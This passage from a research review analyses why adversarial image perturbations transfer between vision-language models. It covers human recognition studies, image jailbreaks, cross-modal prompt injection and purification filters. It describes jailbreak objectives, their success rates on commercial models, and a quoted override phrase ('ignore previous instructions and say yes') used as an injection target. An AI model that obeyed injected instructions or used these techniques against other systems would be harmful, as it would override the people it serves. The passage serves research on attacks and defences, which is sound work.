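| The same 48 patterns | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner | 2 | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |
| 3D objects with an adversarial texture | 2 | 59.6% | 50% | 19% |
| Handwritten digits with altered pixels | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% | 6% |
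| 10 patterns, random alternatives | 4 | 49.8% | 25% | 33% |
| The same 10 patterns, similar alternatives | 4 | 28.5% | 25% | 5% |

People were evidently using partial clues, such as colour or curvature, to rule out labels that didn't fit. As the number of labels grew, the last column fell from 48% to 8% for the same patterns, and from 33% to 5% when the alternatives were similar. It would have stayed about the same if people had recognised some of the patterns and guessed the rest. Partial clues can sway people's choices slightly, but they aren't enough for people to name the target.

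The high figure for photographs with a patch of noise is weak evidence for the picture explanation, because that attack is unusual. It can change the pixels in the patch by any amount, and its designers noted that the patch sometimes looks like a miniature of the target. The altered digits are also unlike the usual attacks, since some had 14% of their pixels changed. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could read a perturbation made of tiny changes to every pixel.

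Dujmović and colleagues also chose 20 patterns that ten classifiers labelled confidently and nearly always in the same way. People again did better than chance with random alternatives, but worse than chance with similar ones. They should have read these patterns especially well if knowable noise were right. Two classifiers agreed on a label more than 90% of the time, while a classifier and a person agreed about 10% of the time.

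The researchers picked the similar alternatives by eye, so the low score shows that people thought other labels fitted better, not that the patterns looked meaningless to them. Still, we would expect a low score if the patterns shared only general features with the target. Ten classifiers agreed on labels that people could not pick out from close alternatives, so an image can fool many models without being a picture people can recognize. But all ten were convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and closely related networks seem to share the most fragile features, so the patterns might not have worked on CLIP.

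Forced choice is a poor way to measure whether people can name the target. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test with ten class labels and a "Cannot tell" button to separate recognition from lucky guesses. A test with no labels would be an even better check of the picture explanation, since people would have to identify the target from the image alone.

### Perturbations from adversarially trained classifiers

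Perturbations have much larger effects on people when they come from classifiers trained to resist attacks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. The perturbations came from four versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and three trained to resist perturbations of overall size 1, 3 and 10 respectively, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

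Gaziv and colleagues limited the overall size of a perturbation to 30. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by about 20 on the scale of 0 to 255, but individual values can change more. An attack with a pixel budget of 16 can reach an overall size of at most 24 on the same image. Random noise of size 30 does not disrupt people's recognition of objects.

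When the perturbations came from the classifier trained at size 3, people chose the target animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. On the same scale as before, that is a detection rate of about 55%. People still chose the target 55% of the time when the source images were arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media. Perturbations from the ordinary classifier did not make people more likely to choose the target. Untargeted perturbations from the size-3 classifier stopped people from reporting the original animal about 90% of the time, and the effect was much the same for exposures between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

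Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that people can name the target when the perturbation is added to an image. Participants had a list of nine animals, but a vague clue such as colour is unlikely to produce 60% agreement across such different targets. So a perturbation only somewhat larger than usual can depict its target clearly enough that people report it instead of the original object, and a model that does the same is hardly making a mistake.

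Springer and colleagues found that attacks transferred better to CLIP from surrogates adversarially trained with perturbations of size 1 than from those trained at size 0.1, which suggests that CLIP shares few of a ResNet's fragile features. For people, surrogates trained at size 1 produced little targeted effect, and those trained at size 3 worked best. So people seem to share even fewer of those features than CLIP does, although the two studies used different attacks and budgets.

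In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) found a similar contrast with models that predict brain activity. They fitted 14 standard networks and several adversarially trained ones to scans of people looking at photographs, so that each model predicted the response of brain regions that react to faces, bodies or places. They then computed perturbations to raise or lower the predicted response.

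A pilot test suggested that people would not notice perturbations with an overall size of 5. At that size, perturbations from one standard network strongly changed its own predictions but had little effect on the others. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks transferred somewhat better. McNeal and Ratan Murty then let each perturbation grow until it had a fixed effect on the network it came from. For the standard networks, the perturbations were uninterpretable noise, small enough that the images looked the same. The adversarially trained networks required much larger perturbations, which visibly changed the images, for example by making them look more like faces or less like them. These perturbations also transferred reliably, especially to other adversarially trained networks.

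The more readable perturbations transferred better, as the picture explanation predicts, but they were also much larger. Random noise of the same size had less effect, so size alone does not explain the transfer. Enlarging the perturbations from standard networks to the same size would have been a closer comparison. The study also tested only models of brain responses, and the researchers judged for themselves what the images showed.

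Despite these results, adversarially trained classifiers can still categorize images differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two such classifiers confidently disagreed. One might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. When 60 people chose between the two labels, each of the four classifiers in the study agreed with them about half the time, while the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time.

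The average over the four classifiers had to be 50%, because each picture was designed to make two of them disagree, and every human answer agreed with exactly one of the two. The 50% figure therefore shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. Reznik and colleagues got more direct evidence from 17 other adversarially trained classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

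The pictures show that an adversarially trained classifier can label an image as the target even when it doesn't look like the target to people. Using such a classifier as the surrogate makes a recognizable picture more likely but doesn't guarantee one. These results don't contradict those of Gaziv and colleagues, because the pictures were not small alterations of photographs.

### A plain overlay shown to people

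Gaziv and colleagues also ran, in effect, an overlay control on people, blending each source photograph with a random photograph of the target animal until the change reached the size limit. A typical pair of ImageNet photographs is about 130 apart on their measure, so at a limit of 30 the blend was roughly 23% target and 77% source. People chose the target no more often for these blends than for unaltered photographs.

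The overlay may still have been legible. The participants had to choose the category that best described the image, so someone who saw a faint cat over a clear dog would rightly answer "dog", but might have named the cat if asked. An attack on a vision-language model has to change what the model reports as the main object, and an overlay could fail to do this to people even if they could name what it shows.

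Optimised perturbations of the same overall size as the blended ones did change people's judgements, and patterns that people can't see or use cannot explain that. The optimised perturbations must have depicted the target much more effectively than blending did, perhaps by reshaping parts of the source animal instead of competing with them. The same could happen with models, so even a large gap in success between a plain overlay and an optimised attack would not by itself be evidence of hidden patterns.

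## Attacks whose goal has no visible appearance

If the picture explanation is right, attacks should transfer poorly when their goal has no appearance, such as making a model comply with any request, however harmful. Researchers have mostly studied such goals through jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The early results fit this prediction closely. However, these attacks optimise the image differently from M-Attack, which could explain their poor transfer regardless of what the perturbation depicts.

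### Jailbreak images that failed to transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models. They collected harmful requests qₙ, each with a compliant answer rₙ, and searched for a single image x that made those answers as probable as possible:

minimise over x: − Σ over models Σₙ log p(rₙ | qₙ, x)

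This objective depends only on the words the model produces and includes no target image or embedding. The attack could set every pixel to any value, so it had far more freedom to draw a picture than a budget of 16 allows.

The images always worked on the models used to compute them, even for requests left out of the optimisation. They had little or no effect on other models, whether the researchers had used one surrogate or eight. Transfer was no better when the surrogate and victim shared an image encoder or a language model.

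Partial transfer appeared only between near-copies. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the answers were. When the victim had started from the same weights as the surrogate but trained on extra data, the image raised the victim's score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The surrogate's score with the image was about 87.5%. An image computed on an early version of a model also worked to some extent on later versions, but less as training continued. Using eight near-copies of the victim as surrogates gave almost complete transfer, with one exception.

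The exception involved the connector, the part of the model that converts the image encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Developers often train the connector alone first, then together with the language model. This victim was trained in both stages, and the surrogates only in the second. That difference was enough to prevent transfer, even though the victim and the surrogates started from the same weights.

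The picture explanation predicts these failures, but they are weak evidence about which visual patterns models share. If two models have the same image encoder, and training adjusts only the other parts, the encoder gives both models the same output for the same image. Both models therefore receive any pattern it detects, whether faintly visible or hidden. An attack that doesn't transfer between them must fail later, in the connector or the language model.

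Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned an earlier report of successful transfer. That report counted any answer that did not begin with a stock refusal as a success, and did not measure how often the victims complied without the attack. For one of the published examples, Schaeffer and colleagues gave the victim the same request with no image and got almost the same answer.

### Inputs and internal representations

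In a 2025 follow-up, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that attacks on a model's input can transfer, while attacks on its internal representations usually can't. They illustrated this with two networks that compute the same function in different ways. The first network's output is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input and w is a list of weights. The second rotates the representation and adjusts the weights to compensate.

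Changing the input x has the same effect on both networks. But if an attacker adds δ directly to the representation, the outputs change by

w · δ in the first network and w · (Qδ) in the second,

where Q is the rotation. If Q is random and the representation has H dimensions, the average size of the second effect, relative to the strongest attack on the first network, is about √(2/(πH)). For H = 4,096, a common size for language models, this is just over 1%, and the effect is as likely to help the attacker as to hinder them.

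Gupta and colleagues argue that image jailbreaks fail to transfer because, for the language model, an image acts more like a change to its internal representations than like an input, since it arrives through a connector that each model has learned separately. In their tests, no two models represented the same images similarly just after the connector. When the researchers skipped the encoder and connector and optimised the language model's image input directly, the attacks transferred. Text jailbreaks also transferred between some of the models, with success rates on new models ranging from 0% to 100%.

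This explains why jailbreak images fail, but it leaves open why M-Attack succeeds when its images also pass through a different connector in each victim. M-Attack may succeed because it makes the encoder's output resemble the output for a real photograph. Every connector has learned to translate photographs, so the victims should all interpret that output in much the same way. A jailbreak image can produce encoder output unlike that of any photograph, and each connector may translate it differently.

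The study covers only models with a separate connector. Gupta and colleagues note that other researchers also found poor transfer between models that process images and text together from the start. They suggest that those models represent images differently too, but they did not test this.

### Disruption and injection

An attack can change a model's answer without producing the output the attacker wanted. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) scores these outcomes separately. Disruption means the answer differs from the model's answer to the clean image. Injection means the answer contains something from the attacker's chosen phrase, or from its theme, that the clean answer does not. A language model rates injection as confirmed if the phrase appears almost word for word, partial if a close variant appears, and weak if only a fragment of the theme does.

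They first optimised an image to make several open models output a given phrase, then used AnyAttack's generator to turn that image into a perturbation with a budget of 16. They tried seven phrases on seven photographs and screenshots and collected 6,615 answers from four models. A simple text comparison counted 66.4% of the answers as disrupted, while the language model rated 46.6% as substantially different. Only 50 answers (0.76%) contained any trace of the phrase, and two of those contained it almost word for word.

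One of the four models, BLIP-2, gave the same answer every time. Without it, the text comparison shows disruption in 99.6% of answers and some injection in 1.1%. Liu and Lao compared the altered images only with clean ones, so random noise of the same strength might have caused much of the same disruption.

The rates for individual phrases bear more directly on the picture explanation:

| Phrase | Answers with any trace of it, out of 945 |
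|---|---|
| "visit www.example.com" | 15 |
| "buy now with 50 percent discount today" | 15 |
| "tell me your card number" | 12 |
| "the election was rigged and stolen" | 4 |
| "contact support@fakecorp.com for help" | 3 |
| "best computer brand is apple" | 1 |
| "ignore previous instructions and say yes" | 0 |

The phrases that did best were those for web pages, advertisements and payment documents, which have a recognisable look. The order to ignore instructions, which has no such look, had no detectable effect. Some of the weak injections also read like descriptions of a picture. For example, a model described a photograph of a dog as containing advertisements and posters. But the numbers are tiny, and the scoring favours phrases with an obvious theme. A mention of promotional material counts towards the discount phrase, but it is hard to say what would count as partly obeying the order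 to ignore instructions.

Both nearly word-for-word injections put the web address into a description of a code screenshot. On a shipping bill, an attack aimed at "card number" produced "account number" instead. Liu and Lao suggest that injection works best when an answer similar to the phrase would already fit the image.

Every model VisInject scored had also served as a surrogate in the first step, so it does not really test transfer. The only outside test was one attempt on GPT-4o, which noticed distortion, read the code correctly and did not mention the web address. The low injection rate may also come from the second step, which had to pass the phrase through a CLIP embedding of an abstract image. The distinction is still useful for comparing attacks. M-Attack's success rates measure a form of injection, because the victim's description has to resemble the target's, whereas a jailbreak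 score that counts every answer without a refusal can include nonsense.

### A jailbreak image that did transfer

More recent work shows that an attack can transfer even when its goal has no visible appearance. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) computed a single jailbreak image on one open model. With this image, five other open models complied with 52.2% of harmful requests from a standard set, compared with 6.0% without the attack. On a milder set, three commercial models complied with 32.3% of requests, compared with 20.0% without the attack.

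The attack also adds fixed wording to each request. LLaVA complied with 91% of the requests in the standard set when it received this wording with no image, so the table below leaves it out and averages the other three victim models in Cui and colleagues' comparison of different versions of the attack. The wording may also account for part of the gain on the commercial models.

| Version of the attack | Compliance, surrogate | Compliance, three other models |
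|---|---|---|
| Added wording, no image | 10.2% | 4.3% |
| Image without constraints | 63.3% | 13.1% |
| Image with constraints, optimised for exact words | 57.7% | 23.9% |
| Full attack | 72.7% | 45.9% |

The constraints are moving, rotating and resizing the image at random during optimisation, and penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The image had no discernible structure until these constraints were added, when it developed patterns that look like text. Cui and colleagues suggest that these patterns transfer because vision-language models have all learned to read text in images.

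The picture explanation could fit this result, because an image can contain a written instruction even if the instruction can't be drawn. But Cui and colleagues don't report that anyone could read words or find any other meaning in the patterns. Moving and resizing the image also reduces overfitting, as cropping does in M-Attack. And the pattern fills the whole image rather than slightly changing a photograph, so the result doesn't show that a faint perturbation could do the same.

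### Perturbations aimed at the content of a request

Other apparent counterexamples have goals that are easier to picture. *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP to pull an image towards the text of a particular harmful request, with a budget of 8. When a request has no image, the method generates one to match it. The requests can therefore be illustrated, at least loosely, and the perturbation starts from an image that already relates to its goal.

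That starting image accounts for much of the success. On the open model MiniGPT-4, the unaltered image succeeded 45% of the time, the image with random noise 46%, and the full attack 60%. Elsewhere in the paper, the full attack averages 70% on the same model, so the 15-point gain over the unaltered image is not much larger than the 10-point difference between the paper's two results for the full attack. The attack averaged 52.3% on three commercial systems, but Li, Cao and colleagues do not report how often the unaltered images succeeded there, so we can't tell how much of that rate is due to the perturbation.

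Gupta and colleagues list *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) among the exceptions to the pattern of failed transfer, but classify it, along with AttackVLM, as targeted rather than universal. A targeted attack seeks one particular result, which may well have a visible appearance, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues wanted a single image that would make a model comply with every request. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether this difference explains why the targeted attacks transfer.

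*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder case for the prediction. The attack changes only the image but aims to make the model perform a different task from the one in the user's text. It succeeded 66.4% of the time on models whose internals the attacker couldn't access. A change of task has no obvious appearance, but Yang and colleagues specify the goal with a target image as well as a target instruction, so the perturbation could still depict part of the goal. Using the source image as the target image and changing only the instruction would separate the effect of the instruction from that of the target image.

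The result also fits poorly with Gupta and colleagues' account. The attack optimises the image to match internal representations in the middle layers of a surrogate's language model, which should make the attack specific to that surrogate.

### Whether the objective matters more than the goal

M-Attack differs from Schaeffer and colleagues' attack in two ways. It matches embeddings instead of optimising output text, and it has a goal that can be drawn, which theirs did not. Either could explain the difference in transfer. Matching output text lets the optimiser exploit quirks of the encoder, the connector and the language model, while matching embeddings involves only the encoder and also pushes its output towards that of a real image. Both advantages of matching embeddings would remain even if people couldn't see the patterns that moved the embedding.

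Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that their images failed to transfer because there were too many possible images to choose from. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one, so the extra models hardly constrained the search. They estimate that there are about 10^2,000,000 possible images, compared with at most 10^100 possible strings in a well-known text attack that does transfer. But M-Attack transfers even though a budget of 16 on an image of 224 by 224 pixels allows about 10^228,000 perturbations, so the number of possible images can't be the whole explanation.

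Cui and colleagues' comparison shows that the objective can matter even when the goal stays the same. Under the same image constraints, rewarding answers with a similar meaning instead of exact words raised compliance on the three other models from 23.9% to 45.9%. Both versions optimised the model's output, so this doesn't show that matching embeddings would do better.

Matching embeddings is not enough by itself. When Li, Cao and colleagues simply matched the image to the request's text in CLIP, success on MiniGPT-4 fell from 45% with the unaltered image to 18.2%. This may reflect a weak version of the method, because they used a single encoder, and M-Attack also did much worse without its ensemble or its cropping.

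The poor transfer of early jailbreak images therefore only modestly supports the picture explanation. A fairer test would repeat Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment with the same models and the same kind of objective, but optimise the image to make the models answer "a dog on a beach". If those images also failed to transfer, the kind of objective would be the more likely cause of the poor transfer.

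## Shrinking and filtering the perturbation

If a perturbation transfers because it depicts the target, the attack should fail once the picture is too faint to recognize. An attacker can make the picture fainter by using a smaller perturbation budget, and a defender can try to remove it by filtering the image before the model receives it. Both make the attack succeed less often, but this is limited evidence for the picture explanation, because both also weaken patterns that people can't see.

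### Replacing image content at a budget of 4

*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) measured how small a perturbation can be and still make a model report a different scene. It tested a white-box attack on Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, using perturbations computed on that same model.

Qwen3-VL's image encoder gives the language model a sequence of tokens, each of which is a list of numbers for one small block of the image. There are four such sequences, one from the encoder's last layer and three from earlier layers. The attack, TokRA, resizes the target so that each of its tokens covers the same region as the corresponding token of the source. It then makes each pair of tokens as similar as possible:

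maximise over δ: (1/4N) Σₛ Σᵢ cos( fₛᵢ(x + δ), fₛᵢ(t) ), subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε

Here fₛᵢ is token i of sequence s, and N is the number of tokens in each sequence. M-Attack matches one embedding per crop, so a cat's ears can appear wherever they improve the match, whereas TokRA ties each part of the target to its own position. The language model receives only these tokens from the image, so matching them both adds the target's content and removes the source's.

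The researchers then asked the model four questions, each in a new conversation:

- What is the main object?
- What does the image show, in one sentence?
- Does the image contain the target object?
- Does the image contain the source object?

They counted a replacement as complete if the model named the target as the main object, confirmed that the target was present and denied that the source object was present. They counted it as partial if the model confirmed the target but failed either of the other two tests. The usual similarity score can't separate these outcomes, because a description that mentions both objects may still score well.

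The results for 469 pairs of photographs were similar on Qwen3-VL and its predecessor:

| Budget | Qwen3-VL confirms target | Qwen3-VL, complete replacement | Qwen2.5-VL confirms target | Qwen2.5-VL, complete replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.0% | 8.7% | 38.8% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 80.6% | 38.2% | 79.5% | 33.0% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 64.4% | 96.4% | 66.1% |

At a budget of 16, complete replacement on Qwen3-VL reached 72%. The confirmation rates are probably a little too high. With another method, PA-Attack, adapted to the same task, Qwen3-VL named the target as the main object less than 1% of the time but confirmed its presence in 8% to 12% of cases.

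At a budget of 4, 42% of the TokRA images produced a partial replacement. We would expect something like this from a viewer who could make out a dim cat on top of a clear dog. The complete replacements are harder to explain this way. In those cases, the model's answer was that the original object was absent, but a change of 4 levels out of 255 leaves that object at almost full contrast.

Adding the target and removing the source were separate problems. Raising PA-Attack's budget from 4 to 16 increased the share of images on which Qwen3-VL denied that the source object was present from 7% to 31%, but the model still almost never named the target. Zhang and colleagues also tried optimising the image to make the model answer with the target's name. This completely replaced the source with the target in about 24% of cases at a budget of 4 and did no better at 16, mostly because the model kept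 reporting the source.

Many of Qwen3-VL's descriptions merged the two scenes. After an attack that turned a dog into a cat at a budget of 4, it described the target's tabby cat lying on the source's sunlit stone steps. When a cat video was perturbed towards a video of sauce, it described a cook pouring and scraping, with a bottle and patterned tiles from the cat video in the background. When a video of a woman outdoors was perturbed towards one of someone peeling a potato, it placed the peeling in the outdoor scene and identified the main object as a banana, which was in neither video.

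TokRA's objective would produce these answers even if the pixels contained no picture, although the answers look like attempts to make sense of two superimposed pictures. The objective moves some tokens close to the target and leaves others near the source, and the language model then describes the mixture. The merging shows how the language model handles conflicting tokens, whatever pixel pattern produced them.

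The most extreme result also came from video, with a budget of 1, meaning each pixel value could stay the same or change by one level. TokRA achieved complete replacement in 35.9% of 128 video pairs and got the model to confirm the target in 70.3%. The same budget had almost no effect on photographs. The videos came from a different dataset, which may explain part of the gap.

A drawing made from changes of one level would be extremely faint, but the study had no human participants and did not test whether anyone could see it. Its figures omit the altered images because the changes are so small. The researchers also did not test transfer or any filter, and they describe their budgets as the perturbation size needed to change one model's output when the perturbation has to do nothing else. Their result does not show that perturbations this small fool other models, but it does show that a tiny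 perturbation can make a model describe a detailed scene, which makes it less safe to assume that a detailed answer requires a readable picture.

The result may not even hold for white-box attacks on other models. TokRA failed to converge on LLaVA-1.5 within the 500-step limit. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, found similar variation with their targeted attack. It succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision at larger budgets, but only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision at any budget.

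### How transfer changes with the budget

Li et al. and Zhao et al. each tested transfer at budgets of 4, 8 and 16. Each row below comes from a single experiment.

| Attack | Victim | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| M-Attack | Gemini 2.0 | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| M-Attack | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 5% | 29% |
| M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
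| M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

Success fell on every model as the budget shrank, though at different budgets. Halving the budget from 16 to 8 made almost no difference on Grok 4.7 but lowered success on GPT-6 Astra by 24 points. The amount of detail fell too. M-Attack-V2 matched every keyword for 50% of the targets on Grok at a budget of 16, 40% at 8 and 15% at 4.

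The perturbations are equally faint for every model, so a single contrast threshold below which the picture becomes unreadable can't explain the results for both Grok and Astra. Grok may be more sensitive to faint content, but then the picture explanation needs a separate threshold for each model, and almost any set of falling numbers would fit it.

Success also falls as the budget shrinks in untargeted attacks, which have no target to draw. *Grounding-Driven Attack* tests an untargeted attack at budgets of 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16, and its success rate rises at each step on all the models tested. But a larger budget doesn't help every attack. The success rate of AttackVLM, which matches whole images, stayed at 3% or below on all five of the recent models at every budget that Zhao and colleagues tried.

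The linear model of transfer used earlier shows why these curves say so little about pictures. In that model, R and C are the robust and fragile parts of the surrogate's gradient that the victim shares, and U is the part peculiar to the surrogate. A perturbation of size ε along this gradient changes the surrogate's score by ε √(R + C + U) and the victim's score by:

ε (R + C) / √(R + C + U)

Halving ε halves the effect on both the surrogate and the victim, whatever the balance between R and C. The victim effect divided by the surrogate effect is (R + C) / (R + C + U). If an attack needed four times the budget to affect the victim as much as the surrogate, U would make up three-quarters of the total. In principle, comparing white-box and transfer results at different budgets could show how much of a perturbation is specific to the surrogate, but not whether the shared part is a picture of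 the target.

The balance between R and C may change in practice, because attackers compute a new perturbation for each budget. Wang and colleagues' experiments on LLaVA suggested that CLIP responds to fragile patterns even at a budget of 4, but to robust ones only at larger budgets. If Grok's encoder resembles CLIP, much of the 57% success rate at a budget of 4 may come from fragile patterns. This inference is tentative, because the LLaVA attacks were untargeted and nobody outside xAI knows what encoder Grok uses.

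### What the filters remove

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, more coarsely for the finer ones. Faint, fine detail often rounds to zero, while broad changes in brightness mostly survive. Researchers usually test attacks at a quality setting of 75 out of 100, which leaves a photograph looking much the same.

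Diffusion purification, or DiffPure, changes the image more. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, add random noise to the altered image and then use a diffusion model to turn the result back into a clean photograph. After t steps of noise, the image is:

x(t) = √α · x_adv + √(1 − α) · noise

Here x_adv is the altered image, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. The noise covers small local structures first. If t is too large, the noise also destroys the content of the photograph, so the defender has to choose an intermediate value of t.

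Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise never makes the distributions of clean and altered images easier to tell apart. This holds for any alteration, including one people can plainly see, so it gives no reason to think purification removes only hidden patterns.

Zhao and colleagues applied both filters to M-Attack-V2, with t = 25 for light purification and t = 75 for strong purification. The unfiltered rates below come from a separate experiment in their paper.

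| Victim | No filter | JPEG | Light purification | Strong purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 72% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 67% | 68% | 20% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 97% | 82% | 56% | 8% |

On GPT-4o, JPEG compression hardly changed the success rate but halved the share of descriptions that matched every keyword, from 40% to 20%. This suggests that compression removed some of the target's detail but left enough for the model to report the general subject. After strong purification, M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 7% of cases, close to the 2% to 6% for far weaker attacks on the same model. Some of its remaining successes may therefore be chance similarities between the two descriptions.

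If the diffusion model uses the standard 1,000 steps, the strong setting, t = 75, is 7.5% of the full process. That is the low end of the range that purification normally needs, which *LightPure* (2024) gives as 7.5% to 15%. With the standard noise schedule, the noise has a standard deviation of about 12 levels at t = 25 and 32 at t = 75, while the perturbation is at most 16 levels.

That is enough to hide a pattern that varies from one pixel to the next, but not a broad shape. If a shape raises every value in a block of 16 by 16 pixels by 16 levels, a viewer can average over the block's 256 pixels, which reduces the noise to about 2 levels even at t = 75, so the shape would still stand out. The diffusion model might remove it anyway when rebuilding the photograph, since few of its training photographs contain a faint second object. The drop to 7% could therefore mean that the attack relied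 on fine patterns, or that the diffusion model erased a broad but faint drawing.

AnyAttack gives some evidence that broad drawings of the target are not what makes attacks succeed. Its perturbation towards a giraffe contained a recognisable outline, which JPEG compression should mostly preserve. But AnyAttack succeeded on GPT-4o only 5% of the time after compression, compared with the 42% that Li and colleagues reported without a filter. The two figures come from different papers, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the drop is even roughly this large, AnyAttack depended on something that compression damages more than the outline.

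*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) tests attacks on four open models. M-Attack-V2's average success rate fell from 78% to 58% after JPEG compression. The paper's own attack succeeded in 70% of cases after compression and 43% after DiffPure. The paper attributes this survival to coarse, skeleton-like structure of the target in the altered images. That explanation is plausible, but the filter results alone don't test it, because they would look the same if the surviving structure were meaningless to people.

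An attack is also more likely to survive a filter if the attacker plans for it. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) describes an attack that influences what an AI agent chooses while using a computer. Its success rate on compressed images was 22.6% when the attacker ignored compression and 41.3% when the attacker optimised for it. Blurring also reduced success sharply, but it changed some pixels by far more than the attack had. A filter like this may defeat a perturbation just by altering the image in ways the attacker didn't expect.

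Attacks whose target can't be drawn as a picture can be particularly fragile. *MissClick* (2026) describes an attack that makes a model click on a chosen point on a screen. Its targeted success fell below 5% after either JPEG compression or a mild blur. M-Attack-V2, whose target can be drawn, survives compression much better, as the picture explanation predicts. But M-Attack-V2's random crops also favour patterns that survive resizing, while the MissClick attack did not account for compression or blur.

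Diffusion purification is also biased towards images that are likely under a diffusion model. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) reports that AdvDiff, an attack that generates its images with a diffusion model, became more successful after DiffPure. An altered image may therefore survive purification because it resembles the photographs the diffusion model learned from, whether or not people can recognise the target in it.

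### Whether people lose the picture when models do

Springer and colleagues suggest that fragile features often belong to visible objects. If so, the visible and hidden parts of a perturbation may disappear together. For example, a filter that smooths away the texture of a cat's fur would both weaken the hidden pattern and make the drawing less distinct.

A better test is whether models stop reporting the target at the point where people can no longer name it. No study seems to have measured both across a range of budgets or filters. Menn and colleagues come closest, but they magnified every perturbation before showing it to people, so their naming test couldn't show when a perturbation becomes too faint to recognize.

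Veerabadran and colleagues varied the budget, but they asked people which of two copies looked more like the target, not what either copy showed. Other studies asked only whether an image had been altered. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked 330 people this question at several budgets, and Zhao and colleagues asked it about M-Attack-V2 at budgets of 8 and 16.

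Even a study that measured both would need two versions of the naming test, one with the perturbations as they are and one with them magnified. A model receives exact pixel values, but a person may not see a change of 4 levels on a screen. If people couldn't name the targets at a budget of 4 but Grok still reported them, the perturbation might contain a good drawing that is too faint for people to see. If people could name the targets after magnification about as often as they could for perturbations computed at 16, the picture would still be there at the smaller budget. If they couldn't, something else would have to explain most of the 57% success rate on Grok.

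The same test would work on purified images. Strong purification almost eliminated M-Attack-V2's success on GPT-4o. If the attack works by drawing a faint picture of the target, people should no longer be able to find the target in those images, even after subtracting the original photograph and magnifying the remainder. If they could still name it, the picture would have survived purification without fooling the model.

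## Comparing attacks at an equal pixel budget

Researchers usually rank attacks by giving each one the same pixel budget, most often 16, and comparing success rates. This assumes that perturbations with the same budget are about equally hard to see, so that the attack with the highest success rate has found the most effective patterns. If the picture explanation is right, that attack may just be the one that draws the target most clearly within the budget, and a plain faint copy of the target might do nearly as well.

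### What the budget limits

A budget of 16 limits how much each pixel value can change, but not the pattern the changes form. Someone could use the full budget by brightening a whole photograph by 16, scattering random changes of +16 and −16 across it, or brightening only the pixels along the outline of a horse by 16. The first would look like a slightly longer exposure and the second like film grain, while the third would add a visible outline of a horse. At the same budget, that outline would be much easier to see against a clear sky than among leaves.

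The budget is also only a ceiling, and attacks differ in how much of it they use. At a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, Zhao and colleagues report an average change per pixel value of about 8 for M-Attack, 10 for M-Attack-V2, 14 for AnyAttack and 15 for SSA-CWA, an ensemble attack from 2023. When they raised M-Attack's step size from 0.25 to 1 at the same budget, its success rate on Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 46% to 87%. They attribute the increase to small steps leaving part of the budget unexplored.

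On Grok 4.7, the gap between AnyAttack and M-Attack is wider when they are compared at an equal average change than at an equal pixel budget. AnyAttack with a budget of 8 and M-Attack with a budget of 16 both change pixel values by an average of 7 or 8. At those budgets, AnyAttack succeeded 9% of the time and M-Attack 95%. When both had a budget of 16, AnyAttack's success rate was 49% and M-Attack's was 95%.

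The same check helps show whether V2 beats M-Attack just by making larger changes. With a budget of 8, V2 changed the average value by only 6, yet it did at least as well as M-Attack with a budget of 16 on four of five recent models, and worse on Gemini 3.8 Flash. So V2's advantage doesn't come mainly from the size of its changes, but it could still come from drawing the target better.

Li and colleagues first state the attacker's problem as finding the smallest perturbation that makes the victim model describe the target. They can't solve that directly, so they compromise by matching embeddings within a fixed pixel budget.

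### How visible a change of 16 can be

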